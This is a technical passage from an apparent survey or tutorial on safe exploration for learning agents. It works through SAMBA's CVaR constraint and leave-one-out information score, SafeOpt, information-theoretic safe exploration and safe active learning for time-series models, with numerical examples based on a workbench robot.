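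Seeking high variance can also draw an agent to the edges of the space it is exploring. *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that with a common type of kernel, such methods tend to measure at the boundaries, which is a poor way to learn about the rest of the space. On a physical machine, those boundaries may also be the limits of its speed or travel. An agent can instead choose trajectories by how much they would reveal about a chosen region. Capone, Noske and colleagues (2020), in *Localized active learning of Gaussian process state space models*, planned this way and got a better model of the region than an entropy-based method in every experiment. This gives the agent less reason to visit distant states, but an informative path can still cross a hazard.

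Researchers have also used similar objectives on real robots. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) score a trajectory by how much it reveals about physical properties such as friction, and concentrate on the properties that the data can determine. Focusing on these properties improved performance by 35 per cent across simulated and real navigation and manipulation tasks. Their objective adds this information score to the task reward and has no separate safety penalty.

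### Errors that build up along a plan

A longer horizon shows the agent more of what lies ahead, which matters even more when it has to obey a safety constraint, but errors also build up along the way. Suppose the workbench robot's model misjudges its position by up to 1 millimetre at each step, and each step can also magnify the existing error by a factor of 1.2. After n steps, the error in millimetres can reach

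1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2ⁿ⁻¹

That is about 7 millimetres after five steps and 72 millimetres after fifteen. A fifteen-step plan that appears to keep the robot 50 millimetres from the edge could therefore take it off the bench.

Planning for information makes this problem worse because it leads the agent towards states where the model is most uncertain. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues' planner uses only the mean prediction, so it treats each predicted state as certain. MAX draws its predictions from different networks, so its imagined trajectories spread out. Even so, Shyam and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested learned a good enough model to plan tasks in the U-shaped maze, and they give compounding errors as one reason. Joseph and colleagues expect the same problem if CIG's imagined trajectories become much longer than 15 steps.

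Little and Sommer compared an agent that planned using a learned model to one that planned using the true dynamics. The second agent learned faster only in the mazes, and even there its advantage was small compared with the benefit of planning at all. This advantage grew with the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

The usual remedy is to plan again after every step. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues compared this with carrying out each plan in full before updating the model. Replanning cut the error on the pendulum from 2.5 to 1.4, but made little difference on three of the other machines. It also takes much more computation, and an agent that can revise its plan at every step may again give too little weight to later steps. When the only aim is to learn, a wrong prediction does little harm because the agent can measure where it has ended up and plan from there, but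 a robot that has already driven off the bench cannot recover by replanning.

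## SAMBA: rewarding information only near what is already known

Replanning comes too late once an agent has fallen off the bench, so an agent that seeks information also needs something to keep it from falling. SAMBA, short for safe model-based and active reinforcement learning, has two such safeguards. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues at Huawei limited how bad a policy's worst outcomes may be. They also replaced the usual measures of information with a score that is high only close to data the agent already has. Their paper first appeared in June 2020, and a journal version with more experiments followed in January 2022.

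SAMBA follows the same loop as PILCO, a method that Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011. The agent runs its current policy on the real system, adds the transitions to its data, and fits a Gaussian process that predicts the next state from the present state and action. It then improves the policy, a small neural network, on trajectories simulated with that model, and takes the improved policy back to the real system. The first policy is random. In the pendulum experiment, each round of policy training used 30,000 simulated steps, while the agent took only about 1,600 steps on the real system during the whole of training. (The "real" system was itself a simulator, separate from the learned model.)

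Inside the model, the agent solves this problem:

minimise λ E[C(τ)] − (1 − λ) E[ζ(τ)] subject to CVaR_α(L(τ)) ≤ ξ

τ is a trajectory, C(τ) is the task cost, which works like a reward with its sign reversed, ζ(τ) is the information score and L(τ) is the safety cost. The last three are discounted sums over the trajectory. CVaR measures the worst outcomes and may not exceed ξ. The weight λ balances the task against information. In the 2020 version, the agent recalculated λ at every policy update. In the journal version, the researchers fixed it at 0.9, which gave reasonable results in all their experiments. Because C and ζ are in different units, this value does not make the task nine times as important as information.

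Many methods that guarantee safety during learning need a safe initial policy or assumptions about how the system behaves. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues wanted to avoid both, so they accept some safety violations while the agent learns.

### A limit on the worst outcomes

A policy can stay within a budget on average cost and still cause rare disasters, like the policy that falls off the bench once in twenty runs. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst tenth. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within the paper's budget of 25, but its average over the worst tenth is 100, four times the budget.

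The formula in SAMBA comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to reduce the risk of an investment portfolio. For a random cost Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The number α is the share of outcomes to leave out, so α = 0.9 keeps the worst tenth. (Tetteh and Fleming use α for the share they keep.) The formula sets a threshold ν and adds the expected excess above it, divided by the size of the tail. In the example with α = 0.9, any threshold from 0 to 100 gives

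ν + 0.1 × (100 − ν) / 0.1 = 100

With α = 0.8, the best threshold is 0 and the CVaR is 50. This is the average cost of the worst fifth of episodes, half of which have a cost of 100 and half a cost of 0. At α = 0, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

On the pendulum, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues defined the unsafe region as angles between 20 and 30 degrees. The safety cost begins further out, at −25 degrees on one side and 75 on the other, and rises steadily towards the middle, so it penalises the agent for approaching the unsafe region as well as for entering it. SAMBA turns the limit into a penalty by adding a multiple of (CVaR − ξ) to the objective and adjusting the multiplier during training. The problem is not convex, so solving the penalised version is not guaranteed to solve the original one.

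Learning with CVaR can be slow. *Return Capping* (2025) explains that policy gradient methods that optimise CVaR usually discard every trajectory outside the tail, which wastes most of the data when the tail is small. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that the policy cannot learn from its good trajectories. Both problems are milder in SAMBA. The trajectories it leaves out of the safety term are simulated, so generating them takes computing time but causes no wear on a machine, and the policy still learns the task from all of them.

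Setting a limit on the tail cost does not ensure that the agent stays within it. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe-learning algorithms, which constrain the average cost, on three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. They then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on a course dense with hazards, including some that targeted CVaR directly. As they tightened the constraints, the robots almost stopped doing the task, yet the tail cost stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25. On two simulated running tasks, however, several methods brought the tail cost within budget and still performed well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the result depends on whether the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

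A further difficulty is that SAMBA can underestimate CVaR, because the calculation uses trajectories simulated in its own model. SAMBA draws each next state at random from the Gaussian process's prediction. Where the model is uncertain, the draws are more spread out and more of them may land in the unsafe region, so the CVaR limit does somewhat discourage the agent from entering places it does not know. But the draws at successive steps are independent, so their errors partly cancel, whereas the model's actual errors may all be in the same direction. If the workbench robot's model were uncertain by 1 millimetre per step, ten independent errors would typically add up to about 3 millimetres, while ten 1-millimetre errors in the same direction would add up to 10.

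### A score from leaving out one measurement

The second safeguard is the acquisition function, which Cowen-Rivers and colleagues designed to lead the agent to new states without taking it far from familiar ones. It is based on how much the model's prediction at a given input would change if one of the model's stored measurements were missing.

They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For a stored data set D with n measurements, the leave-one-out score at an input x is

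ζ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL( p(f(x) | D without measurement i) ‖ p(f(x) | D) )

where f(x) is the unknown value of the function at x, and the sum runs over all n measurements. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the prediction from all the data, and μ₋ᵢ and σ₋ᵢ² the mean and variance without measurement i. Each KL divergence is then

½ [ (μ − μ₋ᵢ)²/σ² + σ₋ᵢ²/σ² − ln(σ₋ᵢ²/σ²) − 1 ]

The first term measures how far the prediction moves, and the other three together measure how much its uncertainty changes. Far from all the data, no single measurement affects the prediction much, so both parts are close to zero.

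Refitting the Gaussian process n times would take computing time proportional to n⁴. SAMBA avoids this by reusing a matrix it already has. Let A be the inverse of K + σₙ²I, the matrix in the prediction formulas for a Gaussian process, let **a**ᵢ be its i-th row and aᵢᵢ the i-th entry on its diagonal. Then

σ₋ᵢ² = σ² + (**a**ᵢ · **k**)² / aᵢᵢ

where **k** lists the kernel values between x and the stored inputs. A similar formula gives the mean. The total time then grows with n³, the same rate as fitting the Gaussian process once.

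The researchers also tried a *bootstrap score*. It splits the data at random into two halves, makes a prediction from each, and averages the KL divergences between them in both directions. The final score is the average over several random splits. Like the leave-one-out score, it is low far from the data, where both halves give nearly the same uninformed prediction. The leave-one-out score led to better exploration in their experiments, so SAMBA uses it.

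### One measurement, worked through

A one-dimensional example shows how differently ζ behaves from the measures in earlier sections. Take the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), a noise variance of 0.1, and a single measurement, with value 0, at x = 0. If the agent leaves that measurement out, its prediction everywhere has mean 0 and variance 1. With the measurement included, the mean is still 0 and the variance is

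σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)/1.1

At x = 0 this is 1/11, so leaving out the measurement makes the variance 11 times as large. The score there is ½(11 − ln 11 − 1), or 3.80. The next table gives the same calculation at other distances, along with the entropy of the function's value and the information gain from a new measurement.

| Distance from the measurement | Variance | ζ | Entropy (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
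|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 3.80 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.048 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.0001 | 1.41 | 1.19 |

Entropy and information gain both rise with distance from the agent's data, so an agent that maximises either moves as far from that data as it can. Because ζ falls steeply with distance, an agent that maximises it returns to the place it has just measured.

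After a second measurement of 0 at the same point, leaving out either one still leaves the other, so the variance rises only from 1/21 to 1/11 and ζ falls to 0.13. After ten measurements, ζ is 0.003. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues describe ζ as increasing where the training data are dense, but in this example adding data makes it smaller. ζ is highest where the agent has been at least once but its prediction still rests on very few measurements.

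Unlike the variance and the entropy, the score also depends on the measured values, through the means. If the single measurement had been 1 instead of 0, leaving it out would also shift the mean, and ζ at that point would be 8.35 instead of 3.80. A measurement that the rest of the data would not have predicted therefore raises the score around it, whether the event behind it was harmless or nearly broke the machine.

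### The claim about immediate information gain

SAMBA scores a whole trajectory by the discounted sum

ζ(τ) = ζ(x₀, u₀) + γ ζ(x₁, u₁) + γ² ζ(x₂, u₂) + …

where xₜ is the state and uₜ the action at step t. The sum trades information now against information later, in the same way that a discounted reward does. This is where the claim about immediate information gain comes from. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues write that "it is not necessarily optimal to seek an action that maximises immediate information gain", because such an action "can ultimately drive the agent to unsafe states". In brackets they explain that by unsafe states they mean ones with low values of ζ.

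That is an unusual meaning of "unsafe". Elsewhere in the paper, a state is unsafe if it lies in a region that the designer has marked as dangerous, such as pendulum angles between 20 and 30 degrees. A low ζ only means that the state is far from the agent's data or, as with the tenth measurement, that no single measurement matters much there. The two meanings cover roughly the same states if the agent has collected its data mostly in safe places. The researchers state this assumption and concede that it does not hold in general. They add the limit on CVaR partly to make it hold, since a policy that stays within the limit should collect mostly safe data.

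The claim depends heavily on the choice of ζ. Suppose an agent with the single measurement above has two options over ten steps, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can stay at distance 0.5 throughout, or repeat the original measurement once, after which the machine slides to distance 2, which represents the unsafe state, and remains there. The totals below treat each step's score as fixed.

| Steps counted | ζ, staying near | ζ, sliding away | Information gain, staying near | Information gain, sliding away |
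|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.80 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3.89 | 3.80 | 4.45 | 6.89 |

With ζ, the greedy agent steps away from its data and the agent that counts ten steps stays near it, as Cowen-Rivers and colleagues describe. With ordinary information gain, the greedy agent stays near its data, and looking ahead makes the distant place more attractive because there is so much to learn there. Repeated measurements would overlap, which lowers both information totals but does not change their order. Summing over a longer horizon keeps the agent close to its data only because ζ is low elsewhere.

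The claim concerns the first of the three causes of harm in the earlier workbench example, planning too few steps ahead. SAMBA uses its CVaR limit to address the second, an objective that leaves out harm. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues cite Buisson-Fenet and colleagues and *Model-Based Active Exploration* as evidence that longer planning horizons help, but neither paper measured safety.

A dangerous place can have a high ζ even when most of the data are safe measurements. Suppose the agent has taken ten measurements at one safe point and one at a dangerous point five units away, all with value 0. Each leave-one-out divergence counts for one eleventh of the score. At the safe point, leaving out one of the ten measurements barely changes the prediction, and ζ is 0.0026. At the dangerous point, the prediction depends entirely on one measurement, and ζ is 0.35, about 135 times as high, so the score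 favours a second visit there. The example is extreme because real measurements rarely fall on exactly the same point. But a robot that has slipped into a hazard once and got out again has similar data, and only the CVaR limit then discourages it from returning.

### Is this new information?

In an appendix, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues write that entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about the output at a new input, and that it is always high far from the data. They intend the leave-one-out score to measure how much a measurement at the new input would teach the agent about the outputs in its existing data. They conclude that the score shows how much the agent can learn about its current model.

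Their argument starts from a proof that leaving out measurement i changes nothing at x exactly when the value at x and the value of that measurement are uncorrelated, given all the other data. If the two are correlated, each carries information about the other, so a measurement at x would have been informative about measurement i if the agent had not already made measurement i. But the agent has made it, and the score is based on a data set that omits the result. In the one-dimensional example, ζ is high at x = 0 because the old measurement already gave the agent ½ ln 11, or 1.20 nats, of information about the function's value there.

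Their reading is easier to defend if "outputs" means the true function values at the measured points, without the noise. The agent is still slightly unsure of these values, and new measurements nearby reduce that uncertainty. In the example, a new measurement at distance 0 would give 0.32 nats of information about the function's value at the old point, compared with 0.022 at distance 1 and less than 0.001 at distance 2. So ζ ranks the options correctly for an agent that wants to know familiar places better, but it exaggerates the differences between them. ζ is about 80 times as high at distance 0 as at distance 1, while the real gain is about 14 times as high.

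The leave-one-out score ranks points in the wrong order for an agent that wants to extend its knowledge. Suppose the agent needs to know the function's value at distance 1, a safe point it has not visited. Measuring there would yield 1.02 nats about that value, and measuring again at the old point would yield 0.012, but the score favours the old point.

Other researchers have also looked for a compromise between staying put and going to the edge. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) studied where to place temperature sensors in a laboratory. Choosing locations by entropy put many of the sensors along the walls, so the researchers instead chose the locations that were most informative about those without sensors. SAMBA's score instead concerns the places where the agent already has data.

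*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proposes an acquisition function that measures how much information a new observation is expected to give about predictions at inputs drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. The paper shows why this choice matters with a Gaussian process that has to predict a function on the interval from 0 to 1. If the agent takes measurements further and further from this interval and spaces them more and more widely, the information it gains about the whole function grows without limit, while the information it gains about the function on the interval shrinks to zero.

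With such a score, a designer who could list some safe inputs could reward the agent for learning about them, including ones it had never visited. The leave-one-out score is low for both safe and dangerous unvisited states, so it cannot distinguish between them. It works better for limiting exploration than for measuring what there is to learn.

### Maps of the score

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues tested SAMBA on five simulated tasks. In the first two, the agent controlled a pendulum and a double pendulum on a cart. In the third, it moved a robot arm's hand to a target in three dimensions. The last two used a car and a simpler point-shaped robot from Safety Gym, a set of test environments from OpenAI. Both of these tasks had a circular hazard halfway between the start and the goal.

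Before training any policies, the researchers recorded 100 steps of random actions on the pendulum and on the double pendulum, fitted a Gaussian process to each set, and mapped the acquisition functions' scores across the state space. They also mapped the scores for the pendulum with 20 and 40 recorded steps. In these maps, entropy would pull a policy towards the unsafe region, as described earlier, while the leave-one-out score was much more conservative and would guide a policy away from it.

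These maps show that the score behaves as its formula implies, but they are weaker evidence about safety than they seem. The data came from random actions taken without any safety rule, so the unsafe region presumably scored low because those actions had seldom reached it. If the hazard had surrounded the starting position, the same procedure would have produced many measurements inside it, and the score could have been high there. The researchers caution that flat maps of systems with many dimensions can only give indications. They wrote in the 2020 version that both of their scores clearly encourage agents to explore safe regions, but in the journal version they write only that the results suggest this for the leave-one-out score.

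### What each part contributed

The main experiments compared full SAMBA with a version that kept the CVaR limit but dropped the information score, and with an unconstrained version of PILCO that had neither. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds, then ran the finished policies for 10,000 steps per seed. The table shows, in thousands, how many of those steps the policies spent in the unsafe region and how much safety cost the agents accumulated during training.

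| Task | Violations: no constraint | Violations: constraint only | Violations: full SAMBA | Training cost: no constraint | Training cost: constraint only | Training cost: full SAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Double pendulum | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| Robot arm | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Car | 7.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
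| Point robot | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The constraint accounted for most of the fall in violations. Full SAMBA avoided 6,250 violations on the double pendulum, 5,900 of them due to the constraint, and 1,300 on the pendulum, 1,100 of them due to the constraint. The information score reduced violations further on every task, but by less. These averages come from only five seeds.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also tried the reverse, using the score without the constraint. They report that it performed very similarly to the unconstrained version, so they give no figures for it. A score that keeps the agent near its data was therefore not enough to make it safe. This is consistent with the earlier example of the lone dangerous measurement, but a simpler explanation is that, with λ at 0.9, the task cost may have dominated the objective and left the score with little influence.

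The score made a larger difference to safety during training. With the car and the point robot, adding it to the constraint cut the safety cost during training to less than a tenth of what it was without the score. Without it, the constrained point robot accumulated more safety cost than the unconstrained one, even though it trained on far fewer real steps.

The score also helped the agents stay within the limit. The researchers tested the finished policies on every task except the simple pendulum, and full SAMBA met its CVaR limit on all four. The version without the score was trained under the same kind of limit but met it only with the car. This may be because the score keeps the policy where the model has data. Simulated trajectories are more accurate there, so a policy that meets the limit in simulation is more likely to meet it in the real system. If so, the score is mainly useful for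 keeping the safety check reliable, and only secondarily for exploration.

SAMBA needed far less experience than methods that learn without a model. On the pendulum it used 1,600 real steps, while the researchers stopped the model-free methods after a million. Most of this difference comes from the Gaussian process, since the unconstrained version of PILCO, which also uses one, needed only 2,000 steps. A safety-constrained version of Proximal Policy Optimization did almost as well as SAMBA in the final evaluation, with 1,700 violations against 1,500, but it accumulated a safety cost of 67,000 during training, against SAMBA's 10. With the point robot, however, two of the constrained model-free methods had fewer violations than SAMBA after training.

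All of the policies committed some violations. If the figures are averages per seed, full SAMBA still spent about 15 per cent of its evaluation steps on the pendulum task in the unsafe region. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues say that a CVaR limit restricts the average cost of the worst outcomes and does not forbid violations. They found that the most important setting was this limit, which they chose by a random search between 0.01 and 0.05. Such a search is easy in simulation, but on a physical robot each value tried would require another training run, with its own accidents.

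The experiments did not test the claim about immediate information gain. A test would compare two agents that differ only in how far ahead they add up ζ, and neither version of the paper includes one. The researchers tried five discount factors between 0.95 and 0.99 and report that the choice did not harm safety. But the same factor also discounts the task cost, and none of these agents was close to greedy, since even at 0.95 a score twenty steps ahead keeps about 36 per cent of its weight.

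Staying near the data can reduce performance. On the robot arm, adding the score to the constraint lowered the average return from −0.57 to −2.27, although both policies reached the target. In the journal version, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that sampling around safe areas can make the agent too cautious and interfere with learning the task. Their example is a humanoid robot that has to learn to stand, then walk, then run. To run, it may have to explore boldly outside the data it has collected. They leave that problem to future work.

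## Safe Bayesian optimisation: learning which settings are safe

SAMBA allows some safety violations while the agent learns. Stronger guarantees are possible when the agent starts afresh after every trial. Suppose the workbench robot repeatedly drives the same short course, with the voltage held constant during each trial, then brakes, and an engineer carries it back to the start. A bad voltage can still send it off the bench, but a safe trial never leaves it stuck. *Bayesian optimisation* is a common way to find the best setting in such problems. The learner fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the trials so far and uses an acquisition function to choose the next setting. Safe Bayesian optimisation also requires every setting it tries to be safe.

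Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They contrast their problem with Moldovan and Abbeel's, in which each action changes the agent's state. In the SafeOpt problem, actions don't change the state, so the algorithms are simpler and the guarantees stronger.

### Growing a safe set from a seed

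Let f(x) be the quality of setting x, such as how strongly a patient's muscles respond to a pattern of electrical stimulation. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the designer knows to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance between settings. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute a lower bound ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x) for every setting, keeping any tighter bound from an earlier round.
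2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. Find the *expanders*, the safe settings that might enlarge the set. A safe x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the set.
4. Find the potential maximisers, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
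5. Try the expander or potential maximiser with the widest gap between its bounds.

SafeOpt thus uses the lower bound to determine which settings are safe to try and the upper bound to choose among them. For the robot, let f be the distance in centimetres between the robot and the edge when it stops, with h = 0 and L = 5 centimetres per volt. Suppose SafeOpt has certified every voltage from 1 to 6, in steps of 0.1 volts, and its bounds at 6 volts are 0.5 and 4.5 centimetres. The lower bound also certifies 6.1 volts. If the true distance at 6 volts were 4.5 centimetres, a trial there could certify every setting up to 6.9 volts, so 6 volts is an expander.

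Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it can reach safely from its seed. SafeOpt cannot safely check whether a better setting lies beyond a band of unsafe ones.

SafeOpt was tested on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode configuration can be painful. An algorithm without a safety rule soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. On random test functions, a method that looked for the best setting within the safe set without trying to enlarge it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, because it did not test the low-scoring settings on the boundary.

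### Information about safety

SafeOpt chooses the most uncertain setting among those that might be optimal or might help expand the safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) introduces ISE, which instead scores a safe setting x by how much a trial there would reveal about whether another setting z is safe. Only z may lie outside the safe set.

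Let Ψ(z) be 1 if z is safe and 0 if it is not. The score is the mutual information

I(x; z) = H[Ψ(z)] − E[H[Ψ(z) | result at x]]

where H[Ψ(z)] = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and p is the model's probability that z is unsafe. This entropy is zero when the model is sure either way, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at even odds. ISE searches over both settings at once:

next test = the x in the safe set with the largest value of I(x; z) over all z

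The expectation has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation, ln 2 · exp(−(μ/σ)²/(π ln 2)), where μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation at z and the safety threshold is zero. If the model gives z even odds, the score becomes

I(x; z) ≈ ln 2 · [1 − √((1 − r)/(1 − 0.082r))], with r = ρ²σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + σₙ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(z) under the model. A trial at x gives the most information about z when the model is uncertain about f(x), the measurement noise is small, and f(x) and f(z) are strongly correlated.

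Suppose the robot's model assigns 7 volts a 50% chance of being safe. The result at 7 volts has a correlation of 0.1 with the result at 1 volt and 0.9 with the result at 6 volts. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

| Voltage tested | Predicted distance from edge (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Information about f at that voltage (nats) | Information about whether 7 volts is safe (nats) |
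|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) uses an entropy criterion within the region the model classifies as safe. This kind of criterion favours 1 volt, where the model is most uncertain. But the robot would be safe at 1 volt whether it stopped 8 or 12 centimetres from the edge, so the trial would improve the model without settling any question about safety. ISE chooses 6 volts, which reveals nearly 60 times as much about 7 volts as a trial at 1 volt would.

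Unlike ISE, SafeOpt needs a value for L. If that value is right, SafeOpt would also pass over 1 volt as an expander. With L = 5, even the upper bound of 14 centimetres at 1 volt would certify settings only up to 3.8 volts, which the robot already knows are safe. If the designer set L to 1, the same bound would appear to certify settings up to 15 volts, so 1 volt would count as an expander, and SafeOpt would choose it because its range is the widest. If L were 50, no setting would count as an expander.

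Unlike ordinary information gain, ISE doesn't favour settings merely because the agent has avoided them and the model is uncertain about them. Suppose the model predicts that 12 volts would take the robot 20 centimetres beyond the edge, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Ordinary information gain favours testing 12 volts because the model is more uncertain about it than about 1 or 6 volts. But the prediction is four standard deviations on the unsafe side of the threshold, so less than 0.001 nats of uncertainty remain about whether 12 volts is safe. When the model can't yet tell whether a setting is safe, ISE can investigate it only by testing related settings that it has already certified as safe.

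### Experiments, and a search for the optimum

Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with the expansion stage of StageOpt, a later version of SafeOpt that enlarges the safe set first and optimises afterwards. On 100 random two-dimensional functions, ISE certified more of the space as safe in the same number of trials than StageOpt with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. A variant of SafeOpt that uses the Gaussian process instead of a Lipschitz constant to find expanders did about as well as ISE. All the methods defined the safe set the same way, and on average no more than about 0.05 per cent of their trials were unsafe.

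They also used ISE to explore the settings of simulated controllers. For a pendulum with a speed limit, ISE eventually certified the whole safe set. For a pole balanced on a cart, it needed about as many trials as StageOpt. Its advantage over StageOpt was clearer when measurements were noisier in some parts of the space, because noise enters ISE's score but not StageOpt's. The main computational difficulty with ISE is searching over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions.

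Knowing which settings are safe does not reveal which is best. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) therefore scored each safe setting by how much information testing it would give about safety or about the highest safe value of the objective, whichever was larger. Both amounts are in nats, so the designer does not have to choose a weight like SAMBA's λ, though the comparison works best when the objective and the safety measure have similar scales.

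The researchers also tested the second score alone, restricted to the safe set. It did well when the objective and the safety measure were the same function, because the optimum was often likely to be near the boundary of the safe set. When the two were independent, it did very badly because the score did little to encourage expanding the set. The combined method did about as well as SafeOpt in both cases. Without the restriction to the safe set, the search for the optimum caused several hundred times as many safety violations as the combined method.

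Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, generalise the idea by separating the settings that a learner may test from those it is meant to learn about. For safe optimisation, they test only settings in the safe set, choosing tests that are informative about every setting that could still be the best, inside or outside the set. This avoids expanding the set in directions that the model already shows to be poor. On two synthetic problems and in tuning a quadcopter's controller, their methods matched or outperformed SafeOpt and ISE. Their theory also shows that some uncertainty about a setting outside the safe set can remain even if f is known perfectly throughout the set.

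### Why greedy choice does less harm here

SafeOpt and ISE are both greedy, since they score one trial at a time and do not plan a sequence. In the pit example, the robot lost all its later information by choosing greedily. Here, if the robot tries 1 volt before 6, it wastes one trial, but 6 volts is still available and almost as informative as before. Running a trial does not rule out later ones, and the safe set in SafeOpt never shrinks.

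The guarantee for greedy choice described earlier also applies more naturally here. Hübotter and colleagues note that the submodularity it requires holds exactly for a Gaussian process when the targets include every setting that the learner may test. Greedy choice may still not be ideal, because a trial with a modest score may open up a large new region. A learner that passes over such a trial may expand its safe set slowly, but it does not need to plan ahead to avoid getting stuck.

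Its safety depends instead on whether the bounds are correct. The original proof for SafeOpt uses very wide bounds. Their width depends partly on B, an upper limit on the function's norm (a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel), and on γ, the most information that the trials so far could have yielded. With B = 1, γ = 1 and a permitted failure probability of 5 per cent, the range extends about 90 standard deviations either side of the mean on the first trial. A later formula gives about 4.2 if the noise scale is also 1. Under the original formula, the robot could certify neither voltage in the table, whereas the later one would let it certify 1 volt but not 6.

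Bottero and colleagues used 2 in their 2022 experiments, which limits the risk of each trial but not of the whole run. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of had used such a rule of thumb, which invalidates the proof. Tighter valid bounds still require B, which is hard to know for a real machine. A 2025 follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, concludes that the safety of these algorithms cannot currently be ensured in practice while they depend on such a bound.

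Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on L and a limit on the noise instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that these are also unknown, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

### When each test starts where the last one ended

Many machines do not start afresh between tests. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018, corrected 2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, studied a high-pressure fuel injection system. Its pressure depends on recent values of the engine speed and a control signal as well as the current ones, and a bad combination can damage it. Their agent changes these inputs along a series of straight ramps, each starting where the last one ended, so it can choose only the next end point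 η:

next end point = the η with the largest det Σ(η), subject to P(every point on the ramp is safe) > 1 − α

Σ(η) is the covariance matrix of the model's predictions at points along the ramp. Its determinant accounts for overlap in the information those points provide, as does the joint information gain described earlier. A second Gaussian process predicts safety. Unlike ISE, this method gathers information about the machine's dynamics and uses safety only as a constraint.

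The risk limit α has to apply to the whole ramp, because the risks at its points accumulate. Zimmer and colleagues prove that, if the safety model's uncertainty estimates are correct, setting α to δ/N keeps the chance of any violation over N ramps below δ. For 250 ramps and a total risk of 5 per cent, α would be 0.0002. Their main experiment on the injection system used 250 ramps but a much higher α, at least 0.5, and the system interrupted any ramp that exceeded the pressure limit.

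On a simulated system, the agent learned the dynamics and the safe region faster than an agent that chose at random among ramps that met the same limit. When the researchers removed the limit, violations averaged more than 40 per cent.

The 2024 correction shows how linked tests weaken the case for greedy choice. The original paper stated that the average uncertainty along any sequence of ramps shrinks as the agent learns. The corrected theorem covers only ramps that start at the same points as the agent's own. It therefore shows that the agent learns what it can do from the points it visits, but leaves open whether those are the right points to visit.

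The safety limit is similarly short-sighted because it covers only the next ramp. Every point on a ramp can be safe even though no safe ramp continues from its end. An operator may be able to restore an injection system by reversing the last change to its inputs, but if a robot ends a safe stretch at full speed, a few centimetres from the edge, there may be no voltage that stops it in time.

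## Looking far enough ahead and keeping a way back

An agent can lose its last chance to avoid an accident several steps before the accident happens. Thomas and colleagues compare a car that can no longer stop for a pedestrian with one that still has room to slow down, but only if it starts before the danger is immediate. The second car needs to look no further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

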